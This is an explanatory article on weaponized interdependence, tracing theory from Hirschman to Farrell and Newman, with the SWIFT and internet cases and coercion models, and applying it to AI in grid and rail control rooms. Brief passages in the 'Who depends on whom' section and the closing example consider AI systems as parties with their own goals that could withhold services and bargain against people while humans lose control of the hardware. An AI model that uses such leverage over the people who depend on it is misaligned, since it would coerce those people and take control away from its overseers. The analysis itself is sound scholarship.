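# Weaponized interdependence and AI-operated infrastructure

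## What do interdependence and AI-operated infrastructure mean?

Weaponized interdependence is the use of a controlling position in a shared network to coerce others who depend on it. For example, a government with authority over the main channel for international payments can order the channel's operator to shut out a foreign bank. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the practice in 2019, but scholars have studied how exchange between countries creates power since at least the Second World War. The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence. Companies and public bodies are introducing AI into the control rooms of power grids and railways, and anyone who can halt such a system may gain power over the people who rely on it.

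### Why unequal dependence gives power

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the core of the argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller south-eastern neighbours as a leading case. Trade benefits both partners, he reasoned, so either government can hurt the other by stopping it. The one whose country would suffer less has more power over the other. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, those goods might make up only 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. Closing the border would force the small country to find new buyers for half its exports, while the neighbour would have to replace only that 2 per cent. The large country may never need to close the border, because ministers in the small country know this and will hesitate to oppose it.

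Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. A large state can create it deliberately. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI supply chains, summarizes Hirschman's idea as a state steering commerce toward smaller partners and then exploiting the resulting dependence. Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which trade strengthens a country directly by filling its stockpiles and shifting its purchases to partners it trusts. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect again in today's stockpiles of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. He also notes that international financial markets, which were inactive when Hirschman wrote, are now a major arena where governments apply this kind of pressure.

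Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977. The book defines interdependence as mutual dependence in which exchange has significant costly effects on both sides. Where there are no significant costs, it uses the term interconnectedness. A country that imports all its oil depends heavily on continued deliveries, whereas a country that spends the same sum on furs, jewellery and perfume could do without them. The definition does not require that anyone benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union were interdependent during the Cold War because each could destroy the other. Shared gains do not end quarrels either, since oil-exporting governments and oil companies both like high prices but still fight over who keeps the money.

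Most relationships are lopsided, and Keohane and Nye argue that power comes from this imbalance. The party that would lose less from a change can threaten it at less risk to itself. But they treat lopsided dependence as only a first estimate of each side's bargaining position. The weaker party may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was against the United States. The stronger party may have divisions at home that keep it from using its advantage. Economic pressure can also provoke an armed response. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

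### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Saying that one party "would lose less" is ambiguous without specifying when the losses are compared. For example, two commuters take the same train to work, and one Monday the line closes without warning. Both arrive two hours late and lose the same pay. By the following Monday, one is driving to work at slightly higher cost, while the other, who has no car or bus route, is still losing two hours a day.

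Sensitivity is how much a party loses from a cut-off before it has had time to adjust. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after adjusting as well as it can, including the cost of the adjustment (the petrol, in the driver's case). The commuters have the same sensitivity but very different vulnerability.

Keohane and Nye use oil to illustrate the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their petroleum may look equally exposed to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. They also plot the losses of three imaginary countries over time. With policies held fixed, the area under each country's line measures its total sensitivity. When governments can change their policies, Country A, which the shock hits hardest at first, reduces its losses almost to nothing, while B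 and C continue to suffer losses. Ranking the countries by early losses would therefore wrongly identify A as the most vulnerable.

A high import figure is easy to mistake for vulnerability. When Keohane and Nye were writing, the United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but they decline to call it vulnerable without knowing how much money and time a substitute would take. Their fuller example is the grain trade of 1972–75. The United States was sensitive to Soviet purchases, which drove up its grain prices sharply, and the Soviet Union was sensitive to the supply of American surpluses. But the United States could store the grain, accept lower prices at home or give more of it away as food aid, while the Soviet Union's main alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The Soviet Union was therefore much more vulnerable, and the United States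 could use the trade as a bargaining tool so long as the interest groups that profited from the sales did not take control of the policy.

Keohane and Nye conclude that vulnerability is usually a better guide to power than sensitivity, and that a state which exploits an opponent's sensitivity but ignores the underlying vulnerabilities is likely to fail. This conclusion needs care when applied to infrastructure, because a party may be able to extract a great deal from sensitivity alone when the damage comes within minutes. An oil importer has months to ration fuel and sign new contracts, but a power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and a hospital without electricity cannot wait for energy policy to change.

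### Hubs, chokepoints and leverage

A hub is a point in a network that a very large share of the traffic passes through, such as an airport where most of a region's routes meet. A chokepoint is a hub or supplier that others cannot quickly go around, so closing it hurts them. Many hubs are not chokepoints, because traffic can easily take another route. A supplier can be a chokepoint without carrying any traffic, for example a factory that is the only source of an essential part.

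Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, test whether an asset is essential, has few substitutes and comes from a source so concentrated that an adversary could plausibly cut it off. Their example is nitrate in the First World War. Germany needed it for explosives, Chile was the world's principal supplier, and the British navy lay between them. A present-day example is the machinery that prints the most advanced computer chips, which according to Akimitsu comes from a single company. Akimitsu adds that losing such an input is a greater danger than paying more for it. The input is often a small part of the finished product's cost, so even a steep price rise adds little to the total, but losing the input altogether stops production.

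An outside option is the best alternative a party has if it stops dealing with the other. The driver's outside option was the car. Leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening to withhold something or do harm. A good outside option weakens the other side's leverage, so a chokepoint becomes less useful to its holder once customers start building a way around it. The holder's own outside option is usually worse than it would like, because a supplier that cuts off its customers loses their money.

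### What counts as AI-operated infrastructure

AI-operated infrastructure refers to power, transport, finance, communications and supply systems in which AI makes operating decisions, with or without a person's approval, rather than only advising on them. Automatic devices have disconnected faulty power lines without human intervention for decades, but software can now prepare or make a wider range of decisions, from forecasting demand to choosing among plans for a congested network. A scale of three degrees shows how far a given system has moved from advice to operation.

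At the lowest level, AI gathers information and proposes options, but a person makes and carries out the decision, so the infrastructure is not yet AI-operated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of European grid and rail operators, calls this AI-assisted full human control. It places GridOptions at this level. GridOptions is one of the first AI tools used in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool predicts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers staff several plans for relieving them, with the advantages and drawbacks of each.

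At the next degree, the first that counts as AI operation, the system chooses an action but carries it out only after a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend this arrangement for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure.

At the highest degree, AI acts alone. A supervisor may watch and be able to interrupt, or there may be no routine human role, as in balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for people. Sharma and Pursiainen treat these as separate modes, but they draw the crucial line between a human who must approve and a human who may override, and the three-degree scale uses the same line. Even when AI acts alone, people can still set its goals and safety limits. The EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, though it requires high-risk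 systems to be built so that people can oversee them.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, has one of the better-documented AI systems of 2026. Owners of power plants and lines must ask the operator before taking equipment out of service, and it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission lines every day. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each outage day. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that a set of AI agents called AI Genie now checks more than 500 of the next day's requests against models and past cases each night in under eight minutes, flagging anomalies before the reviewers start work. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes an earlier stage,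 in which grid operators tested each of four agents separately because such systems can "hallucinate", or produce false statements.

AI Genie only advises, so it does not make the Californian grid AI-operated. Some of its agents are labelled "autonomous", but unprompted they only analyse, monitor and answer questions, and human reviewers make the final decision on every request. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the system, so the account of its benefits comes from an interested party. The account also gives no figure for how far the 40 hours have fallen.

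Other systems are harder to place. In July 2026, a Chinese hydropower company launched an AI operating model for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. People's Daily Online's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that the platform handles forecasting and dispatch, which means deciding which plants run and when. "Handles" could fit any of the three degrees, depending on whether an engineer signs off each dispatch order and has time to read it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators, and an overloaded operator may approve whatever appears on the screen.

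A system's place on this scale is also a poor measure of how much its operators depend on it. A control room can come to rely on a tool that only advises, if staff numbers shrink or skills fade through disuse. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks that designers should guard against. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of how utilities use AI cited "growing dependency" as a risk. A system that acts alone creates little dependence if staff can switch it off and return to manual control within hours.

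### Who depends on whom

People discussing AI and interdependence tend to conflate three pairs of parties. Hirschman wrote about states. No court can enforce a bargain between two states, and either may respond to economic pressure with force.

The relation between a provider and a user of AI is different. AI Genie runs only in data centres that OATI owns and operates, so OATI could stop the service. If it did, it would lose a customer and might face a lawsuit, and the grid operator could look for another supplier. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is entering a similar relation. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes work with Tapestry, a project of Alphabet's innovation lab, to bring AI into the national control room. Keohane and Nye expected their framework to cover relations between companies and governments as well as between states. In their example, an oil company's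 contract allows it to set output and prices, and the company seems stronger until the host government realises that it can bear the consequences of tearing up the contract.

People and AI systems would form a third pair if AI systems came to act as parties with their own goals and something to withhold. In a cut-off, a government fears unemployment and shortages, and a company fears losing revenue. What an AI system would lose is less clear, because it depends on the system's goals, and so on its alignment, the degree to which those goals match what people want.

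An argument about interdependence that works for one pair of parties can therefore fail for another. Exporters who would suffer from a trade war may lobby their own government against starting one, but AI systems might not contain any such lobby. A customer can take a software company to court, but a state whose supplies a rival has blocked usually has no comparable remedy. A vendor that controls the servers may always be able to switch an AI system off, but people in general can switch AI systems off only while they control the hardware and can manage without the service.

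The pairs also overlap, which makes them easy to confuse. If AI Genie stopped working, the Californian operator would call OATI, because it depends on that company even though the tool it had lost was an AI. If the American government ordered Alphabet to withdraw from the British control room, a company would cut off the service, but the dispute would be between two states.

Relations between states and between providers and users have a track record, but relations between people and AI systems as separate parties mostly lie in the future. Companies and governments own the machines that run today's AI, and human workers build, repair and power them. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines, energy and factories to maintain and expand themselves without human labour, does not exist. Claims about how such systems would bargain with people have to rest on theory and on analogy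 with how states, or providers and users, deal with each other.

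## How does control of a network hub become coercive power?

If its large neighbour closed the border, Hirschman's small country could, at least in principle, look for other customers. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a kind of pressure that is harder to escape. A bank that loses access to the world's main payment-messaging system cannot get around the loss by turning to a friendlier bank abroad, because that bank uses the same system. The power comes from the structure of the whole network, so a government that has it can use it even against countries it hardly trades with.

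Farrell and Newman argue that companies build shared networks because these are cheaper than separate ones. As the networks grow, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Each hub has offices, servers and staff somewhere, so it falls under some country's laws. If that country's government has agencies with the power to direct whoever runs the hub, it can read the traffic or stop it. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the companies that built the networks in Farrell and Newman's two cases did not plan it.

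### Why networks grow lopsided

The simplest explanation for lopsided growth is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to points that already have many links. Suppose bank A is linked to banks B and C, which are not linked to each other. A fourth bank joins and links to one of the three, and each bank's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of links it already has. A has two links and the others have one each, so A's chance is 50 per cent and theirs are 25 per cent each. If the fourth bank chooses A, A's chance of being chosen by a fifth bank is still 50 per cent, but B's and C's chances fall to about 17 per cent each.

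These small early advantages add up. When the imaginary network reaches 101 banks, A will have about 15 links on average, and the fifty-first bank to join will have 1.4. If newcomers chose their partners at random, A would average fewer than six. A can reach this position just by being early or lucky, even if its service is no better than B's.

Farrell and Newman also identify several forces that strengthen the pattern in real networks. Many services become more useful as more people use them, so newcomers prefer those that others already use. Operators save money by routing traffic through a central point. Organisations at the centre also learn more, which makes them more attractive partners. Once a hub exists, a rival has to persuade many users to move at the same time, so a better product is not enough. Facebook kept its users for this reason even when competitors offered more privacy.

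Keohane and Nye expected the inequalities in global networks to shrink as participants filled in the missing links. Farrell and Newman argue that inequalities have grown in the most important networks, and they cite studies that found the United States and Britain exceptionally well connected in world finance. They do not extend the claim to all trade. Oil, for example, has many sellers and a liquid world market, so no single point controls access to it.

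### Watching and cutting off

A government can use a hub in two ways. The first is to gather information by watching what passes through it. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. A government with access to a payments hub can learn about a transfer between two foreign banks that have no business in its territory. It can use this information to anticipate an adversary's moves, to negotiate, or to find the people and companies that an adversary relies on.

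The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or deny others' access to the hub. In *Network and Structural Power*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2026) points out that using this power on one target leaves it available for use on others. A government that has shut one bank out of a network can threaten the next just as easily, whereas soldiers sent to one country are not available for another.

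Watching a hub's users and cutting them off can also work against each other, because a bank that has lost access to the hub will send its payments by another route, where the hub's government cannot see them.

Both effects predate 2019. Before the First World War, London was the centre of world trade finance and insurance, and Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on. British planners could see where strategic goods were going and prepared to disrupt their enemies' economies by cutting off their access to the network. Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

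### The two conditions

According to Farrell and Newman, a government must meet two conditions to gain coercive power from a network hub. It must have effective legal authority over the hub or physical access to it. It must also have domestic institutions that are able and willing to use that authority, meaning agencies with suitable powers, and laws and norms that do not forbid the action.

A government with legal authority over a hub and the institutions to use it can monitor the hub's users and cut them off. If its laws allow surveillance but give no agency the power to order companies to exclude a customer, it can only monitor them. The European Union has legal authority over SWIFT, the payment-messaging system, because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. But the EU's powers over finance are split among many bodies, and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so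 it has rarely been able to use that authority alone. The EU is much more effective in data privacy, where it has well-developed institutions. When several governments have authority over a hub, they may need to agree before any of them can close it.

### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. It is now one of the world's most powerful chokepoints, although banks created it to avoid depending on one. Until the 1970s, banks sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, then developed an electronic system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Its competitors in Europe and the United States did not want to depend on that system, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative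 in 1973. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

When SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it. European competition law added to the concentration. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network, and still more institutions joined.

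Governments had already noticed what they could learn from SWIFT's records. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and said the authorities should ask the banks. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell recalls that the FBI tried to subpoena the data and SWIFT replied, roughly, that it did not do subpoenas. SWIFT could call on allies in the US Treasury, where officials believed their job included protecting the financial system from US security agencies.

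After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury reversed its position and concluded that it could lawfully compel SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of all its records in a data centre in Virginia. Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, the Treasury secretly used the messages to trace the money and contacts of suspected terrorists. When the programme became public, European politicians objected on civil-liberties grounds. The United States sent its secretaries of state and the Treasury to defend it, and the dominant parties in EU politics quietly accepted it on condition that the United States shared the results. SWIFT was already a hub in the 1990s, so its position in the network cannot by itself explain why the American government got the data in 2001 and not before. The Treasury's change of attitude can explain the timing, which is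 good evidence that domestic institutions matter.

SWIFT cut off sanctioned Iranian banks a decade later. In 2010, 19 banks and 25 other institutions in Iran relied on its network. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign started by prominent American policymakers, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the US Senate's banking committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT. The EU had its own worries about Iran's programme, and in March it prohibited messaging companies from serving the banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT then disconnected those banks, a step that its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

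Iran's major banks, including its central bank, lost their main link to international payments. Iran's foreign minister made ending this exclusion a top priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement granted it. The exclusion clearly hurt Iran and gave the other side a concession to offer. Its contribution to the agreement is harder to judge because Iran was under other sanctions at the time, including a European embargo on its oil.

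Later events fit the theory less neatly. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, while the EU opposed him. Farrell and Newman had reasoned that Washington might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe. SWIFT nevertheless removed key Iranian institutions, saying it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. The threat of American sanctions apparently influenced SWIFT more than the wishes of the authorities where it is based. "Legal authority over the hub" therefore has to include the power to punish the people who run it, wherever they are.

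### The internet

The internet's designers wanted a network without a centre, in which data could travel around any blockage. Many people in the 1990s concluded that governments would never control it. But its physical parts became concentrated. When Farrell and Newman wrote, roughly 300 undersea cables carried 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) still puts the number at only a few hundred. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

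Online business became concentrated too. A 1996 US law protected companies from liability for most of what their users posted, so firms such as Facebook and YouTube could grow very large without checking everything. A handful of American companies came to store much of the world's data.

After September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) took advantage of this. The government's own lawyers eventually found the agency's first large programme, STELLARWIND, to be illegal. Under a later programme, PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. Telecommunications companies such as AT&T also had to help the agency copy data in bulk from the cables and exchanges they operated, including other companies' data. The agency tapped the links Google used to synchronise its data between countries, without the company's knowledge. Michael Hayden, a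 former director of the NSA, called this kind of surveillance "a home game for us". European governments spied as well, but they had fewer hubs on their own territory and relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share. The documents Edward Snowden released in 2013 led to reforms, which mostly protected Americans.

American officials made no comparable effort to shut countries out of the internet. They had few legal means to do so, because the United States had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control. They also saw little reason to try, because three successive administrations believed that an open internet would spread democracy and help American companies. Officials wrote exceptions into the sanctions on Iran so that technology firms could support openness there. During the Iranian protests of 2009, an official asked Twitter to postpone a technical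 shutdown, but the request caused controversy and the government did not publicly repeat it. In 2016 the government gave up its remaining authority over ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names.

Farrell and Newman chose the internet as a contrast to SWIFT because the United States could use it to watch others without its allies' consent but could not use it to cut them off. The contrast is real, but the case does not show whether the United States lacked the power to cut others off or the desire to do so. The example of WikiLeaks, which published secret American documents, suggests that desire mattered a good deal. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021), a review of a book of responses to the theory, describes how, under US pressure, payment companies stopped handling the site's donations, the site lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage.

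Governments can also create institutions that they lack. Farrell gives an example in the Japan Spotlight interview *What Is Weaponized Interdependence?*. The first US restrictions on exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei covered goods with a large share of American intellectual property, and foreign firms kept supplying Huawei with advanced chips. Officials then extended the rules to foreign businesses that relied on American chipmaking equipment or materials. The new rules worked much better, and the United States later adapted them to use against Russia and China's technology industry as a whole.

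### How far does the theory reach?

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the 2021 book he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner defines the term more broadly than they do. He describes a condition in which an actor can use its place in an established network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The actor need not be a state, so it could be a company, including one that sells AI services. The definition also covers power that nobody has used yet.

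Drezner nevertheless warns that commentators have begun to call almost anything "weaponized", and the book contains several weak cases. Russia spent years trying to turn its gas pipelines into influence over its neighbours, with uneven results. Scholars still dispute whether China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects traps the countries that borrow from it. Drezner suggests that hubs are rarer in energy and transport because governments run much of the business there, which makes potential customers wary from the start. Networks built by private firms attract less suspicion.

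Farrell and Newman also worry about stretching the term. In the book's last chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, they distinguish older sanctions, which deny access to one country's market, from newer ones, which deny access to the networks that support the whole world economy. In the November 2022 Japan Spotlight interview, Farrell said more specifically that he would reserve the term for cases in which the target has no good alternative. Dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments through the American banking system, qualifies because a bank that loses it can no longer do global business. China could buy coal elsewhere at a higher price, so Australian coal doesn't meet this test. Medical masks would have been a poor weapon in the pandemic because other countries could soon make their own.

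This reply makes the theory clearer but harder to use in advance, because people often misjudge whether an alternative exists. According to Drezner, American, European and Russian policymakers all believed before 2022 that the pipelines gave Russia structural power over Europe. Europe then found other suppliers, at some cost, while Russia could not find buyers for all the gas it had been sending west.

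Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show the opposite mistake. Farrell classed them as an intermediate case in 2022, reasoning that China dominated the processing because it is dirty work, and that others would quickly take it up if China used its position as leverage. Yet Drezner credits Chinese dominance in rare earths and similar goods with forcing the Trump administration to change course in the 2025 trade war. Alternatives that take years to build are little help in a dispute that lasts months. The test of "no good alternative" therefore needs a time limit, just as the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability depends on whether a country has had time to adjust.

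### Do hubs survive being used?

Each cut-off gives other governments a reason to build a way around the hub. The historian Harold James, a contributor to the 2021 book, thinks dominant powers used to decline by overextending themselves and now risk declining by overusing their networks. Drezner is also pessimistic about American power in his 2026 paper. He argues that Washington overestimates how hard it is for users to leave its networks, and that it increasingly coerces allies, whose participation makes those networks valuable. It also attaches larger demands to its threats. The talks that led to the 2015 agreement with Iran dealt only with the nuclear programme, but in 2018 the Trump administration made twelve demands, eight of them on other subjects. Drezner finds that the United States now coerces more often without succeeding more often, and each target that holds out shows others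 that resistance is possible.

Alternatives to the dollar and SWIFT are growing from a small base. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reports that transactions on CIPS, China's system for cross-border payments in its own currency, tripled between 2020 and 2024. Russia and China now settle at least 90 per cent of their trade with each other in roubles and yuan. But the dollar is still involved in 89 per cent of foreign-exchange trades, and the yuan accounts for less than 3 per cent of global payments. CIPS has 194 direct participants, while SWIFT has more than 11,500 member institutions. These figures exaggerate the gap, since other banks can reach CIPS through a direct participant, but it is still very large.

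Farrell and Newman write that states stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs. In the Krugman interview, Farrell says the situation was never "an equilibrium", because targets will defend themselves or retaliate. But users find it hard to leave because they would have to move together. Europe set up its own channel for trade with Iran after 2018, but many European companies left Iran anyway. Drezner adds that a government can strengthen its position by using a hub rarely, because occasional use deters others without convincing them that they must leave.

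Stuster doubts that use is the main cause of erosion. China might have built its own institutions because it was becoming more powerful, and the mere existence of an American chokepoint gave it a reason to. The record so far cannot settle this, because China's rise and the growth of American sanctions happened over the same years. It does show that two decades of heavy use have not displaced the dollar or SWIFT. Russia's pipelines lost most of their power within a year, but each gas customer could switch to buying from tankers without waiting for the others.

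### Will companies obey?

Private organisations run most hubs, so a government's power depends on their cooperation. *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, a study of the companies that build and operate undersea cables, argues that relations between states and such firms are more contested and changeable than the theory assumes. The SWIFT case partly supports this objection, since SWIFT refused governments' requests for about a decade. American technology companies also worried about looking like instruments of the state, and the NSA took some of their data without asking.

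The theory can accommodate some of this resistance, because a government that cannot make companies obey lacks the institutions that Farrell and Newman say it needs. Their cases also suggest that companies give in once refusal threatens their own access to something they cannot replace. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU made it illegal to serve them, and again in 2018 under the threat of American sanctions. European firms left Iran, even though their own governments wanted them to stay, because they had more to lose in the United States. Foreign chipmakers supplied Huawei until the rules covered the American equipment and materials that they needed themselves. A firm could refuse more easily if it had less at stake in the country giving the order or could move its business elsewhere.

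## When two sides depend on each other, which can hold out longer?

The European companies that left Iran under American pressure had a fairly simple choice, because a company cannot shut the United States out of anything important. When two governments cut each other off, both start losing at once. Which side can hold out longer depends on how large the losses are, how soon they arrive and how much each side will bear.

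### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He proposed that this power equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants something A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A family that wants to build a house depends heavily on its bank if no other bank will lend to it, and much less if several will.

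Dependence usually runs in both directions, so each side has some power over the other. Emerson called the difference in their power the power advantage. When two sides depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but both still have power. Two inseparable friends may be as evenly matched as two casual ones, but each can get the other to do far more. Likewise, two countries with no advantage over each other may be able to hurt each other badly.

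Emerson argued that lopsided relationships tend to change, because using an advantage gives the weaker side a reason to reduce it. A country that imports gas could insulate its buildings to use less, or buy from someone else. It could also offer the exporter something the exporter comes to value, or join with other importers so that the exporter has nobody else to sell to. Getting used to the exporter's demands would make them less painful but would not reduce the country's dependence.

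Emerson did not specify how need and alternatives combine, which he considered a matter for research. His equation also treats dependence as a single quantity, so it does not distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability.

### Why dependence may not buy concessions

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner objected that unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side any political influence. Some invented numbers help explain why. A large country and a small one share gains from trade worth 100. The small country needs the trade more, so the large one bargains hard and gets 70. The large country then asks the small one to close a foreign naval base. The small country would lose 10 by closing it, and the large one would gain 4.

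The large country has already obtained the best terms its position allows, so it cannot add another demand without giving something back. To get the closure, which it values at 4, it would have to give back at least 10 in trade. If it valued the closure at 15, a payment between 10 and 15 would benefit both countries, but that deal would be just as possible if the large country were the needier one. Wagner concluded that political influence requires an exchange of economic for political benefits that leaves both sides better off than bargaining over economic gains alone. Which side depends more on the other does not determine whether such an exchange exists.

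One implication is that a large state that sets its tariffs to extract as much as possible from trade cannot also draw political influence from it. Some readers of Hirschman have noticed that Nazi Germany paid its neighbours more than world prices for their exports, which would suggest that it bought its influence. Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary.

Wagner's argument is strongest when the same government bargains over both trade and politics and has already used its full strength on trade. Often that isn't the case, because private firms set most prices and don't charge customers for the risk that a government might one day stop the sale. SWIFT, a cooperative, charged Iranian banks far less than exclusion would cost them. Governments can therefore find unused leverage. But by Wagner's reasoning that leverage is still limited, because a target that has already given up a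 lot to keep its access has less reason to give up more.

### How large can a demand be?

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) starts from the premise that a target will comply only if complying would hurt it less than the punishment for refusing. The most a coercing state can demand is therefore the difference between how well off the target is with access and how well off it would be without it. The state can widen that gap with threats that make refusal worse or rewards that make compliance better.

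During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while speculators were attacking the pound. Britain withdrew its troops from the canal rather than risk a currency crisis. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas exports after 2022 had less effect, because Russia could sell large amounts to China and India instead.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) contains a formula for the size of the gap. Its main building block concerns the inputs that a country buys from abroad. Let ω be the share of those inputs that the coercing state controls. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers can switch from one foreign supplier to another. If the state withdraws its supplies, the effective price of the foreign inputs is multiplied by

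(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

"Effective price" here means the cost of getting the same usefulness from the suppliers that remain. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and non-financial services, where switching is fairly easy, and at 1.78 for finance, where it is hard. Putting their values into the formula gives these multiples:

| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Goods and other services | Finance |
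|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

A dominant power gains the most leverage from its last few percentage points of control. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that a target facing 95 per cent control has almost no alternative, while at 85 per cent it has meaningful options. They think a rival financial system with a 10 per cent share would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of a dominant power's pressure. China's payment system could therefore weaken American power long before it came close to rivalling the dollar.

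Domestic production reduces the damage from a cutoff. Suppose a country buys 30 per cent of its inputs from abroad, and the coercing state supplies half of those and then cuts them off. With the model's values for goods, foreign inputs become 15 per cent more expensive, but the country's total input costs rise by only about 4 per cent. In the model, this lowers profits by about 14 per cent and national income by about 3 per cent. The coercing state could ask for concessions worth at most that much.

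Clayton and colleagues apply the full formula to trade data and find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. In an earlier version of the paper (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), they also estimate that Russia roughly halved the American-led coalition's financial power over it between 2014 and 2021 by developing alternatives. They say this partly explains why the 2022 sanctions had a muted effect.

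These estimates depend heavily on σ, which is notoriously hard to measure. They also describe the medium run, because the formula assumes that firms have had time to rearrange all their purchases. Only the coercing state can cut off exports in the calculation, so the target cannot retaliate. The formula gives a reasonable measure of one side's vulnerability, but it does not show which of two sides would give in first.

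### Why the first weeks are different

A factory that loses a supplier may be able to redesign its product within a year, but not within a week. Akimitsu reviews some evidence on such sudden losses. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that natural disasters affecting suppliers also caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace. Carvalho and colleagues traced the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake to both the suppliers and the customers of the firms it hit. These were accidents, not attempts at coercion, but the firms had little chance to prepare, so the studies are a useful guide to the first weeks of a surprise cut-off.

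Stockpiles can carry a buyer through those weeks by postponing losses and giving it time to look for a substitute. Without them, the buyer's losses begin when it is least able to adapt.

In the following invented example, A and B could be two states, a company and its customer, or people and AI systems. They stop dealing with each other on the same day:

- A has no stocks. It loses 2 a day from the first day and finds a replacement after 60 days, so it can never lose more than 120.
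- B has stocks for 30 days and loses nothing while they last. It then loses 10 a day until it finds a replacement on day 400, by which time it has lost 3,700.

B is far more vulnerable, since its eventual loss is about 30 times as large as A's. But A is behind at first. Their total losses are equal on day 37.5, when each has lost 75. If A gives in once it has lost 50, it gives in on day 25, while B is still living off its stocks. The outcome changes if both sides can bear more:

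| Loss at which each side gives in | A gives in | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Day 25 | Day 35 |
| 75 | Day 37.5 | Day 37.5 |
| 100 | Day 50 | Day 40 |
| 150 | Never | Day 45 |

A gives in first when both sides can tolerate only small losses, because sensitivity decides the contest, but B gives in first when both can tolerate larger ones, because vulnerability then decides it. Small preparations can also reverse the result. If A had stocks for 15 days, it would reach a loss of 50 on day 40, five days after B.

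The example treats each side's limit as fixed. That is realistic for physical or financial limits, such as a hospital running out of fuel or a company running out of cash, but political limits are more flexible. If A's leaders knew on day 25 that B would give in on day 35, they would have good reason to accept another 20 in losses. B's leaders could also foresee a loss of 3,700 and settle on the first day.

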